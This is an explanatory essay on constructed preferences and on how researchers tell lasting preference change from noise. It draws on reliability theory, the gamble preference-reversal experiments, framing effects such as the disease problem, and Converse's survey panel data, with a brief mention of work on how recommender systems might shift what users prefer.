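# Constructed preferences and the problem of telling preference drift from noise

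## What would it mean for a preference to drift?

A preference is an ordering of options by how much a person values them, such as tea over coffee or surgery over radiation. Economists have traditionally assumed that people already have such orderings and choose the option they rank highest. Since the late 1960s, psychologists have gathered much evidence against this assumption. People often seem to form a preference only when somebody asks for one, and the preference they form varies with the wording of the question, the method of asking and the occasion. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. It complicates the study of how preferences change over time, because a person's answers can change while her preference stays the same, and the answers alone may not show whether the preference has changed.

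A person might rate the same film out of 100 in three sessions, a month apart, and give it 62, then 48, then 71, having forgotten her earlier numbers each time. Rating is one form of elicitation, which is any procedure that gets a person to express a preference. Choosing, pricing and clicking are others. Each of her numbers is an answer, meaning what she expressed on one occasion, without yet assuming anything about why she expressed it.

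Perhaps her ratings reflect an underlying preference, a ranking or valuation that exists before anybody asks and would exist if nobody did. That preference may have moved, in which case she liked the film 14 points less by the second session and then 23 points more by the third. Or it may have stayed at about 60, the average of the three ratings, while her answers varied around it because she was tired one evening or because she can't clearly distinguish a 62 from a 71. It is also possible that she had no underlying preference. In that case, she watched the film without forming a real view and each time assembled a number from whatever came to mind, such as an actor she had just seen in something better or a friend's complaint about the ending.

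The three explanations have different implications for a fourth session. If her liking moved and tends to stay where it last went, the best guess for her next rating is near 71. If her ratings were scattered around a fixed point, the best guess is near 60. If she constructs a new rating each time, a forecaster would do better to find out what is on her mind that day. Noise is therefore variation in answers that does not carry over into later answers. Drift is change that persists into later answers, whether the change is in an underlying preference or, for a person who has none, in whatever produces the answers instead. Both can occur together, as when a liking declines slowly while the answers also fluctuate.

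People often give the same item different ratings on different occasions. *Neuroscientific User Models* (2018), a paper on recommender systems (software that picks which films, posts or products to show a user), describes an experiment in which 67 people rated the same trailers in five consecutive trials. In only 35% of cases did a person give a trailer the same rating every time; in 50% the ratings took two different values, and in 15% three or more. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) compares 1,444 pairs of ratings that members of a film site gave to the same film a median of three years apart. The two ratings were identical in 49% of pairs, and their correlation was 0.86. The trailer experiment is better evidence of noise because tastes had little time to change between trials, although rating a trailer for the fifth time is a different experience from rating it for the first. The film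 figures are harder to interpret because three years is long enough for tastes to change, so the differences could come from noise, drift or both.

### Reliability and stability

Psychologists who build tests have a century-old method for handling scatter. *Reliability* (Revelle and Condon, 2014) introduces it with one author's walk to work, which takes 16 minutes one day, 15.5 the next and 16.5 the day after. Asked how long the walk takes, he should answer 16 minutes, and he can treat the variation as irrelevant. In the general theory, every observed score is the sum of a true score and an error, and the true score is the average that an endless run of repetitions would give. Applied to the film ratings, this method gives an estimated true score of about 60, with a standard deviation of nearly 12 points from session to session.

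"True" has a technical sense here. If the film rater always adds ten points to please the interviewer, those ten points are part of her true score, and averaging will not remove them. More important for the study of drift, the average estimates her true score only if the three sessions were repetitions of the same thing. We can safely assume this for a walk along the same streets, but whether a liking stays the same over three months is the question in dispute.

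Reliability is the share of the variation in answers between people that is not noise:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of noise)

Stability is the degree to which the underlying preference keeps its value from one time to another. Researchers usually express it as a correlation between people's underlying preferences at the two times. (This has an odd consequence: if everyone's liking for a film fell by ten points together, stability in this sense would still be perfect, because everyone would keep the same place relative to everyone else.)

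Reliability and stability are different, though people often confuse them, as an example with two groups shows. In the first group, nobody's liking for the film changes, but the ratings are noisy. Likings vary across the group with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 12. Reliability is then 400 ÷ (400 + 144), or about 0.74, and stability is 1. In the second group, everybody reports her liking exactly, but likings change between the two sessions, so that the old ones correlate with the new at 0.74. Reliability is then 1 and stability is 0.74. A researcher who has only the two rounds of ratings will find a correlation of about 0.74 in both groups.

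When the noise is independent and equally large on both occasions, the correlation between answers equals reliability multiplied by stability. This rearranges what Revelle and Condon call the correction for attenuation, a formula for recovering the correlation between two true scores from the correlation between two noisy measures of them. The correlation of 0.86 between repeat film ratings is therefore equally consistent with unchanging tastes reported with a reliability of 0.86, exact reports of tastes whose stability is 0.86, or a reliability and stability of about 0.93 each.

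Hargens, Reskin and Allison (1976), in *Problems in Estimating Measurement Error From Panel Data*, point out that anyone who uses a test-retest correlation to estimate reliability is assuming that the true scores never change. They counted the articles that the Science Citation Index listed for 240 chemists in each year from 1965 to 1968. Under their preferred model, the count had a reliability of about 0.94 as a measure of how many articles a chemist published in 1967, because the index made few mistakes. The same count had a reliability of only about 0.64 as a measure of the chemist's lasting propensity to publish, because a lean year, though real, is noise when the aim is to measure that propensity.

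Ratings have the same ambiguity. Suppose the film rater gave her 48 on a gloomy evening when she really did like the film less. The number may be an exact report of her liking that evening but a poor guide to her taste in general. The definition above counts the dip as noise because the gloom did not affect her next answer, so noise in this sense need not be a mistake. Revelle and Condon compare the case to weather, where meteorologists study the daily variation that climate scientists have to filter out.

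How much persistence to expect depends on what is being measured. Intelligence scores at age 11 correlated at 0.66 with scores on the identical test 68 years later, while high-school students' ratings of positive mood correlated at 0.34 after three years. Nobody can say in advance where a liking for a film or an opinion about a tax falls between a trait like intelligence and a mood.

### Same option, different question

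So far the film rater has answered the same question every time. In practice questions change, and formal theories of preference require equivalent questions to elicit the same preference.

The requirement comes from the way these theories represent preferences. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* gives the two usual starting conditions. A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if she prefers x to z whenever she prefers x to y and y to z. A theorist can then, with some technical provisos, assign each option a number, its utility, so that she prefers x to y exactly when u(x) is greater than u(y). Maximizing utility means picking the option with the highest number.

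Assigning a single number to each option requires two further principles. Description invariance requires that equivalent descriptions of the options yield the same ranking, and procedure invariance requires that equivalent methods of asking yield the same ranking. Suppose a patient prefers treatment A to treatment B after reading one leaflet, and B to A after reading another that gives the same facts in different words. Her first preference implies that u(A) is greater than u(B) and her second implies the reverse, so no pair of numbers can represent both. The same contradiction arises if she chooses A over B but names a higher price for B. A theorist could avoid the contradiction by giving A a separate number for each leaflet and each method of asking, but those numbers would describe how she responds to presentations of A rather than how much she values A.

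In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman regard description invariance as so basic that theorists build it into their notation for options and rarely state it as an axiom. They then show a case where it fails. Respondents read statistics on two treatments for lung cancer. Of 100 patients who had surgery, 10 died during or soon after the operation and 34 were alive after five years. Of 100 who had radiation, none died during treatment and 22 were alive after five years. Radiation was the choice of 18% of the 217 people who read these figures as survival rates, compared with 44% of the 336 who read them as death rates. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible than patients.

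These were different people, so the result does not show that any one person contradicted herself, but it does show how a study over time could go wrong. If a patient saw survival figures in January and death figures in March, and switched from surgery to radiation, her record would look just like a change of mind.

*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) explains procedure invariance by comparing it to measuring weight. To find the heavier of two objects, one can put them on the two sides of a pan balance and see which side goes down, or weigh each separately and compare the readings. Both methods give the same order. Choosing between two options resembles using the pan balance. Matching, in which a person adjusts some value until two options are equally attractive, resembles weighing each object separately. For example, a person might name the chance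 of winning $750 that would be as good as a 1 in 10 chance of winning $2,500.

Tversky and colleagues also observe that preference is an abstract relation in the theory and gets its empirical meaning from procedures like these. This is a problem when the procedures disagree, as they do in the well-documented cases psychologists call preference reversals, because there is no way to measure a preference without eliciting it, and so no independent way to tell which procedure measured it correctly.

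A researcher who wants to track change can hold the wording and the method fixed, which removes one source of spurious movement. But the results then apply only to the film rater's preference as elicited by one particular question, and a different question might have given a different level or even a different trend.

### Three umpires

Slovic opens his paper with a passage from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler (1990), who borrowed an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls the pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Tversky and Thaler use the joke to illustrate three views of what values are. Values may exist as body temperature does, and people perceive and report them as well as they can, possibly with bias. People may know their values directly, as they know the multiplication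 table. Or people may commonly construct their values during elicitation.

What her ratings of the film show depends on which umpire is right. If people know exactly how much they like things, the ratings are exact and her liking must have changed twice. If a liking is like a temperature, her ratings may be noisy or biased, as thermometer readings can be, but whether her liking changed has a definite answer, even if nobody can find it out. If she had no liking for the film until she rated it, it makes no sense to ask whether the 48 was a mistake, because there was no existing liking for the rating to match.

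Tversky and Thaler thought the research fitted the constructive view best. Slovic agrees, and writes that people do not simply read their preferences off some "master list". But he is writing about important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, such as gambles, careers, houses and surgical treatments. Someone who has drunk coffee every morning for twenty years may well have something close to a master-list entry for coffee.

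Constructed preferences need not be random. A person who draws on the same considerations every time will give steady answers, and will look to an observer like someone with a fixed preference and little noise. The opposite extreme is a non-attitude, a response from someone who has no opinion on the matter but answers anyway.

So preferences can still drift on the constructive view, though in a less familiar sense. Suppose the film rater reads an essay about the director and then remembers it whenever anybody mentions the film. Her ratings fall and stay down. The drift is a lasting change in the material she uses to build her answers, since she had no stored ranking that could change.

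These distinctions matter in practice because some proposals to stop AI systems from manipulating their users depend on telling one kind of change from another. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, would compare how users' preferences change under a recommender with how they would have changed without it. Nobody can observe the same user in both situations, so the comparison needs a dynamics model, which predicts how a person's preferences will change over time or in response to a system. Designers have to fit this model to answers, mostly clicks and choices. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences offer no ground truth to check it against, and that their own method assumes fixed preferences exist. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and argue that elicitation itself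 intervenes in the formation of preferences. But working without a dynamics model is also a problem, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticizes personalized assistants that aim at whatever preferences they currently infer and so ignore changes in the user. Designers whose model treats 62, 48 and 71 as movement will see influence where there may have been only scatter. If her liking really moved, though, averaging the three numbers to 60 will hide the influence.

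## Does the way of asking change what people prefer?

The best-known failures of procedure invariance come from experiments in which people both choose between gambles and put prices on them. In 1968 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein noticed that people went mostly by the chances of winning and losing when they chose between gambles or rated how attractive a gamble was, but mostly by the amounts of money when they named a buying or selling price. Slovic recounts that this led to the prediction that two gambles could be designed so that a person would choose one and then ask a higher price for the other.

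Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, took the prediction to the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. In each pair, one bet offered a high probability of winning a modest amount and the other a low probability of winning a large one. This was a typical pair, with each chip worth 25 cents:

| | If she wins | If she loses | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
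| Safer bet | 11/12 chance to win 12 chips | 1/12 chance to lose 24 chips | gain of 9 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12 chance to win 79 chips | 10/12 chance to lose 5 chips | gain of 9 chips |

Both bets gain 9 chips on average. The safer bet wins 11/12 × 12 = 11 chips and loses 1/12 × 24 = 2, while the long shot wins 158/12 and loses 50/12. A gambler who cared only about the long run would have no reason to prefer either.

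Each participant first chose between the bets and later stated the lowest price at which she would sell each one. The choices split about evenly, but participants priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher. Those two percentages are nearly the same, so a person's choice barely helped predict which bet she would price higher.

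A preference reversal like this can cost money. Suppose a woman prefers the safer bet in a straight choice but values it at 10 chips and the long shot at 15. An experimenter sells her the long shot for 15 chips, swaps it for the safer bet, which she prefers, and then buys the safer bet back for 10. She now has no bet and 5 fewer chips, and the experimenter can repeat the trades for as long as she sticks to her answers. Economists call such a person a money pump. Slovic reports that some participants in the early experiments stuck to their answers and kept handing over money without ever playing a gamble.

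Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, thought the effect would disappear under proper controls. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) lists thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts. Participants might not have taken the task seriously, so Grether and Plott paid them according to their answers. Participants might also have named high selling prices out of a habit of bargaining, or been indifferent between the bets with no way to say so. The earlier experimenters had been psychologists, which might have made people behave peculiarly, so economists ran the new sessions. The reversals persisted under all the controls. Grether and Plott concluded that the inconsistency went deeper than a lack of transitivity and suggested that "no optimization principles of any sort lie behind even the simplest of human choices".

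Other economists gave participants stronger incentives to choose carefully. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the payoffs and made one bet in each pair worth more on average than the other, so that mistakes would cost money. Reilly put the money on a desk in front of the participant and increased the possible losses. He found a somewhat lower rate of reversals than Grether and Plott had, but it was still substantial.

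### One strange preference, or two?

A preference reversal has two possible explanations, and they have very different implications for anyone who hopes to measure preferences.

The woman's preferences might be intransitive, meaning that they go round in a circle. She might prefer the long shot to $5, $5 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot. She would then price the long shot above $5 and the safer bet below $5, but choose the safer bet over the long shot. This reversal would involve no mistake, because her preferences would be real, though odd, and every method of asking would measure them correctly. Some theories of choice allow for such circles. In regret theory, for instance, people judge an option partly by how they would feel about having passed up the alternative, so its value depends on what the alternative is.

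The other possibility is that procedure invariance fails, so the price she names for a bet is not the amount she would treat as equal to it when choosing between them.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, found a way to separate these. The trick is to add a sure sum of money that lies between the two prices and to ask for two more choices. Say that she chose the safer bet over the long shot, but priced the safer bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. The experimenter now offers her $5 against each bet in turn. Her answers can combine in four ways:

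| Long shot or $5? | Safer bet or $5? | What explains the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $5 | Intransitive choices |
| $5 | $5 | She overpriced the long shot |
| Long shot | Safer bet | She underpriced the safer bet |
| $5 | Safer bet | She did both |

In the first row, her prices agree with her choices, and the choices form the circle. In every other row, at least one price contradicts a choice. For example, if she takes $5 over the long shot, she can't also value the long shot at $6 in the sense that matters for choosing.

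The experiment produced reversals at the usual rate of 40 to 50%. Only 10% of them were intransitive. The other 90% violated procedure invariance, and nearly two-thirds of all reversals came solely from overpricing the long shot. "Overpricing" here means pricing a bet higher than one's choices would warrant. Slovic notes that the word doesn't imply that the choices are right and the prices wrong.

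There are reasons to be cautious about that diagnosis. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, point out that the 1990 payment scheme rewarded participants for putting the two prices in the right order but not for getting the amounts right, so it's hard to say that anyone overpriced a bet. A single preset sum can also miss circular preferences. If the woman's preferences are circular only for sums between $5.20 and $5.60, an offer of $5 won't reveal them.

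Loomes and Pogrebna's own experiment met both objections. They gave 184 people a long shot with a 25% chance of £50 and a safer bet with an 80% chance of £12. Participants chose between each bet and a range of sure sums, making each choice four times, scattered among many others. From these choices, the researchers estimated the sum at which a person would take the bet half the time, which gave them a value for the bet without asking for one. Participants also chose directly between the two bets eight times. Finally, they valued each bet four times by moving a slider, under a payment scheme designed to reward accurate values. The researchers avoided mentioning prices, buying or selling, and tried to make the slider task feel as much like choosing as possible.

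Values inferred from choices mostly agreed with the direct choices between the bets. Only 13 of the 184 people showed a reversal, 12 of them in the usual direction. When the same people valued the same bets with the slider, 117 reversed in the usual direction and one in the other. So intransitive choice can explain very little of the effect, as the 1990 experiment had also found. One difference from 1990 was that people, on average, overvalued both bets with the slider, the safer one slightly and the long shot greatly, at an average of £18.32 against £6.55 from choices.

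### Why money counts for more in a price

Tversky and his co-authors favoured an explanation called scale compatibility, which holds that a feature of an option gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. Prices and payoffs are both amounts of money, so payoffs weigh more heavily when people set prices than when they choose. Pricing therefore favours the long shot, whose attraction is its large prize. Slovic gives two reasons to expect this effect. Translating a probability into dollars takes extra mental work, which may weaken the probability's influence, and being asked for an amount of money directs attention to the amounts on the page.

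If this is right, reversals should become rarer when the prizes aren't money. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested this with six pairs of bets. Three had cash prizes, and three had prizes such as a dinner for two at a good restaurant or a week's pass to every cinema in town. Reversals fell from 41% with cash to 24% without. This large drop is good evidence for compatibility, but 24% is still a lot, so something else must be producing reversals too.

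The hypothesis also applies to choices without gambles. Tversky and his colleagues offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. In a direct choice, 74% took the earlier payment. When asked for the smallest immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each payment, 75% named a higher sum for the later one. More than half of the participants reversed their preference, and because neither payment involved chance, the way people understand probabilities can't explain the reversal.

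Schkade and Johnson studied the process more directly by recording how long people kept each piece of information open on a computer screen. People whose preferences reversed spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while the others showed little difference. In the second experiment, people also started from an anchor, such as the payoff, and adjusted their answer. People tend to stop adjusting too early, so they end at a higher price when they start from a prize of 79 chips than when they start from a prize of 12.

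Compatibility can't fully explain preference reversals, because they also occur when the response scale stays the same. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes a study in which participants imagined hiring a programmer to work in a language called KY and stated, in dollars, the salary they would pay. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. People who saw both candidates would pay the experienced one more, about $33,200 against $31,200. People who saw only one candidate would pay an average of $26,800 for the experienced one and $32,700 for the one with good grades.

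Hsee and his co-authors explain this by how easy each feature is to judge alone. Students at a university that grades out of 5 know that 4.9 is excellent. They have no idea whether 70 KY programs is a lot until they see a candidate who has written 10, so the number of programs starts to matter when the candidates are compared. (Different people saw each candidate alone, so the ranking from those separate ratings comes only from comparing averages.) A study of a dispute between neighbours found a similar reversal. Of the participants who compared two settlements, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each, but 71% of those who rated the settlements one at a time gave the equal split the higher rating.

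### Could it all be random error?

People give different answers to the same question on different days, so some reversals will happen by accident. A woman who slightly prefers the safer bet might carelessly price it below the long shot. This explanation seems at first to have a problem. Careless errors should produce the opposite reversal about as often, but experimenters rarely find people who choose the long shot and price the safer bet higher.

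But random error can produce lopsided results, and Loomes and Pogrebna show how with a worked example. Imagine 100 people who have identical, perfectly transitive preferences apart from some randomness. They choose each bet half the time when offered the two together, and each bet is worth £6 to them in the sense that they would take £6 over it half the time. Their choices about the safer bet are less erratic, however, so that as the sure sum rises they switch to it more sharply. Now offer them £8. They take the long shot over £8 with probability 0.27, and take £8 over the safer bet with probability 0.93. The chance that one person prefers the long shot to £8, £8 to the safer bet and the safer bet to the long shot is then

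0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5 ≈ 0.126

while the chance of the opposite circle is

0.73 × 0.07 × 0.5 ≈ 0.026

About 12 or 13 people will have preferences that cycle in the usual direction, and two or three will have preferences that cycle in the other. A statistical test based on symmetrical errors would wrongly indicate a systematic bias in these people.

Imprecision can also bias prices in one direction. David Butler and Graham Loomes took up MacCrimmon and Smith's suggestion that many people know the value of a bet only to within a range. In Loomes and Pogrebna's pair, the safer bet pays at most £12, so nobody could sensibly value it above that. People could sensibly value the long shot at anything up to £50. Someone who isn't sure what either bet is worth, and picks a figure from the sensible range for each, will tend to pick a higher one for the long shot.

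This account makes a prediction that mere carelessness does not. Suppose people must instead state what chance of winning a third, larger prize would be as good as each bet. The safer bet pays out 80% of the time, so the answer for it can run up to 80%, while the answer for the long shot can't sensibly exceed 25%. Because the safer bet now allows higher answers, people should reverse in the opposite direction, choosing the long shot but giving the safer bet the higher number. Butler and Loomes (2007), in *Imprecision as an Account of the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, looked for both patterns of reversal and reported both, the second apparently for the first time.

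Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015), in *On preference imprecision*, measured this kind of imprecision in people's valuations of lotteries and found that it behaved coherently, so it isn't just sloppiness. In the later *Imprecision as an Account of Violations of Independence and Betweenness*, Butler and Loomes had participants say whether they "definitely" or only "probably" preferred one lottery to another as the experimenters gradually improved or worsened one of them. They also cite an experiment by Bateman and others in which two lotteries came out worth about 50% more when people ranked them among mostly worse lotteries than among mostly better ones. If people have only a vague idea of what a lottery is worth, it is not surprising that they judge it by comparison with the others.

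The error account has to be taken seriously, but it leaves much of the slider experiment unexplained. The valuations were noisy, and only 16 of the 184 participants gave each bet the same value on all four occasions. Yet of the 117 people who reversed in the usual direction, 102 had chosen the safer bet all eight times, which an indifferent person would do once in 256 tries. And 85 of them valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safer bet could pay, but chose the safer bet every time.

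Uncertainty about the long shot's value doesn't explain the results well either. When participants could have £11 for certain, they chose the long shot only 15% of the time, so they were fairly sure it wasn't worth more than £11. Yet when the same people valued it using a slider, their average was more than £18.

The correlations are even harder to reconcile with the idea that the two methods are noisy measures of one thing. Loomes and Pogrebna compared how participants ranked relative to one another under each method. People's slider values for one long shot correlated at 0.92 with their slider values for another, similar long shot, but at only 0.17 with the values inferred from their choices about the same bet. If both methods had measured one underlying valuation with some error, slider values should have been a reasonable guide to choices, but they were consistent mainly with other slider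 values. Loomes and Pogrebna infer that the two tasks trigger quite different mental processes, and they decline to say that either one reveals a true preference.

Noise and bias probably both contribute to reversals. Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, timed people's choices and found that those involved in a reversal took significantly longer than others, as one would expect if people reverse more often when the two bets seem close. They explain their results as a combination of noisy evaluation and overpricing of the long shot. The share attributed to each depends partly on the model. Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues, in *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions*, warn that a different assumption about the noise can radically change how the same choices are interpreted.

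### Markets that make reversals disappear

Economists did eventually eliminate preference reversals, but trading alone was not enough. Knez and Smith still saw reversals when they let people trade the bets in an experimental market. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien still saw them when they used inconsistent participants as money pumps, making trades that exploited their inconsistency. Slovic credits Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether, in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1996), with eliminating reversals. Their markets combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

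These results fit what economists call the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have preferences all along but need practice to find out what they are, and that a market gives them this practice. But the results would also fit if traders were only learning to avoid losses. A trader who keeps losing 5 chips to the same sequence of offers has a good reason to make her prices match her choices, whatever she thinks of the bets. She can stop the losses either by asking less for the long shot or by starting to choose it. Her consistency at the end therefore shows that she has learned not to be exploited, but not that she had her final ranking from the start.

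These conditions are also unusual. A person choosing a cancer treatment or a house doesn't make that choice twenty times in an afternoon and pay a fine for each contradiction. The markets show that people can become consistent about simple bets under pressure, but I think they show little beyond that.

### Two descriptions of one disease

Reversals between choosing and pricing require two tasks, while framing effects require only a change in how the same task is described. Tversky and Kahneman published the most famous example in 1981, and it appears again in their *Choices, Values, and Frames*. Participants imagine that the United States is preparing for a disease that will probably kill 600 people, and they choose between two programs. One group of 152 people read that the first program would save 200 people, and that the second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds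 chance of saving nobody. The first program was chosen by 72% of this group. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first program, and that the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first program.

Both programs save 200 people on average, and the two versions describe the same outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky explain the switch by the starting point from which people judge the numbers. If the starting point is 600 deaths, the programs offer gains, and saving the first 200 people feels more than a third as good as saving all 600, so the certain option is attractive. If the starting point is no deaths, the programs offer losses, and 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so the gamble looks better because it gives a chance that no one dies.

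*The Influence of Individualism-Collectivism on Risk Preference and Framing Effects* uses answers to the problem from 90,999 people in 54 countries or regions as a measure of risk preference. Researchers who measure risk preference this way have to pay close attention to which version people read, because the original participants looked cautious in one version and daring in the other.

According to *Reference-Point Theory*, the size of the effect depends on how sympathetic the victims are, the format of the problem, how soon the outcomes will happen, whether participants have to give reasons, and individual traits such as how much a person enjoys thinking. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) pools experiments on one explanation of framing, in which people decide by asking themselves a series of questions and the frame influences which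 question comes first. The average effect of the frame was 0.92 standard deviations, roughly the difference between 70% and 30% of people choosing an option. When experimenters changed the order of the questions, the effect fell to 0.39, or about 59% against 41%. The percentages in the original disease problem, the first published result, work out to a larger effect of about 1.2 standard deviations.

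### Do the words tell people something?

Participants may be more reasonable than this suggests. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie have argued that logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information, because listeners learn something from the speaker's choice of words. A person who calls a glass half empty has probably seen it fuller. Similarly, an official who says that a program will save 200 people may be hinting that it's a good program. A participant who acts on that hint is responding sensibly to new information, which doesn't violate description invariance.

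A version of this objection applies to the disease problem because its wording is incomplete. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the 400 who will die, and "400 people will die" has the opposite omission. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* describes an experiment in which Druckman told participants both that 200 people would be saved and that 400 would die. Participants given this complete wording showed no framing effect.

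A description that mentions both saving and dying has little frame left, so a better test completes each description in its own terms. One group reads how many people will be saved and how many will not be saved, and the other reads how many will die and how many will not die. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-choice framing effects result partly from mismatched option descriptions*, traced part of the usual effect to comparisons in which the two versions mention different halves of the outcome. A follow-up, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, found that some of the effect remains after the missing information is added, so missing information seems to explain only part of the original result.

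Hints are harder to exclude than gaps, because any wording might carry one. Still, Kahneman and Tversky report several results that are hard to explain by hints. The effect persists when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. People are usually puzzled when they are shown that their answers conflict. After rereading the problems, they still want the certain option in one version and the gamble in the other, but they also want to be consistent. If they had taken the two wordings to convey different information, they would presumably defend their answers by pointing to the difference.

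Some of their other problems leave little room for hints. In one, which they ran with real money, participants had a 25% chance of reaching the second stage of a game, and chose beforehand between a certain $30 and an 80% chance of $45 if they got there. Of these participants, 74% chose the certain $30. Others chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. These are the same gambles, since 80% of 25% is 20%, but only 42% chose the $30. Both versions give all the numbers, and it's hard to see what a speaker would be hinting at by dividing a game into stages.

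In another problem, Kahneman and Tversky asked 150 people to make two decisions together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of the 150, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The other two options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way, but only 3% chose them. When a separate group of 86 people saw the combined options, everyone picked the better one. A hint might make someone more cautious or more daring, but it can't make it sensible to give up $10 whatever happens.

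The finding about the order of questions supports the same conclusion. If people responded only to information in the wording, the order in which they went through the considerations shouldn't matter much. Changing the order removed more than half of the effect, so a good part of it must arise from how people put together an answer. Some of the rest could still come from hints in the wording.

### When a new question looks like a new preference

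Because these effects are systematic, they can look like real change to someone who studies preferences over time. Suppose a survey had asked Loomes and Pogrebna's 184 participants to choose between the two bets in January and to value them with a slider in March. In January they would have picked the safer bet 80% of the time. In March 85% of them would have put the higher value on the long shot. An analyst who recorded only which bet each person preferred would wrongly conclude that the group had become much more willing to take risks within two months.

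More data of the same kind wouldn't correct the analyst's mistake. Averaging over more people, or asking each question several times, reduces noise, but the gap between the methods is systematic and would remain. If the survey kept the slider in May and July, the apparent taste for long shots would show up each time, just as a real change of taste would. And because slider values agree so well with each other, the analyst would find her new measure highly reliable and might trust it more for that reason.

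The way options are presented can also change people's preferences outside surveys. Hsee and colleagues describe a home buyer who first sees several houses together and rejects them all, then has to accept or refuse new ones as they come on the market. She may start to care more about features that are easy to judge without comparing houses, and her agent may think her taste has changed.

Kahneman and Tversky recommend framing a problem in more than one way to see whether the preference holds up. A researcher studying preferences over time can take the same precaution by asking for both choices and prices on each occasion. If a woman's choices and prices both move towards the long shot between January and March, a change of method can't be the reason. If only her prices move, as they might after she has lost money in one of the trading experiments, she has changed how she sets prices, but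 it is still unclear whether she likes the long shot any less.

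## Do people give the same answer when asked the same question again?

Keeping a survey's wording and method the same prevents researchers from mistaking the effect of a new question for a change in preference. Even then, people's answers change, often by a surprising amount.

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, researchers at the University of Michigan put the same policy questions to the same sample of Americans. The political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of the answers in 1964, and others in his field have argued about it ever since. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everybody had flipped a coin.

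People rarely changed their answer about which party they identified with. Among the policy questions, they were most consistent about school desegregation and about job and housing discrimination against Black Americans, and less consistent about foreign aid. They were least consistent about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business.

Perhaps people were changing their minds. But real changes of mind tend to accumulate. If a woman is slowly turning against foreign aid, her 1960 answer will usually be further from her 1956 answer than her 1958 answer was, so the correlation between answers should be lower over four years than over two. Converse found that it was about the same. (He needed the third interview to see this. With only two, as Zaller and Feldman (1992) point out, nobody can tell systematic change from random fluctuation.)

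Converse thought the only plausible explanation for this pattern was that some people had a firm opinion and never changed it, while the rest had no opinion and answered at random every time. He called these random answers non-attitudes.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 people have fixed opinions and the other 700 flip a coin at each interview. Between the first two interviews, about 350 of the coin-flippers switch sides and the other 350 give the same answer twice by chance. With the 300 who have fixed opinions, that makes about 650 people who don't switch. Under this model, everyone who switched must be a coin-flipper, so their second answers should not help predict their third. The people who didn't switch include everyone with a fixed opinion, so their second answers should help somewhat.

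Converse tested this model on the question about electric power and housing. Under the model, the correlation between the 1958 and 1960 answers should be 0 among people who had switched sides earlier and 0.47 among people who hadn't. The actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49. Other questions fit the model less well, and Converse supposed that a small third group really was changing its mind about those.

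### Vague questions or missing opinions?

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed inconsistent answers mainly to vague questions. One question asked whether the government should see to it that everybody who wants work can find a job. It isn't obvious how much the government would have to do to "see to it", or where "agree" ends and "strongly agree" begins. Someone with a settled opinion might interpret these phrases differently in 1958 and 1960, and so give two different answers without changing their mind. Achen modeled this vagueness, estimated its size, and concluded that it explained nearly all the inconsistency in Converse's data. He also estimated that people differed only slightly in how well they understood the questions, which is hard to reconcile with a population split between people who have opinions and people who don't.

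It may seem odd that Achen could explain the same data so differently when Converse's model had fitted so well. But the fit proves less than it appears to. Go back to the 1,000 people, and suppose now that all of them have fixed opinions, half on each side, and that each gives the answer matching her opinion 77.4% of the time. The share who take the same side twice is then

0.774² + 0.226² ≈ 0.65

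or 650 people, as before. A switcher's second answer is still no guide to her third, because a person who said yes and then no is exactly as likely to lean towards yes as a person who said no and then yes. Even the number who take the same side in all three interviews is the same, at about 475. With an evenly divided yes-or-no question and three interviews, nobody could tell Achen's population from Converse's.

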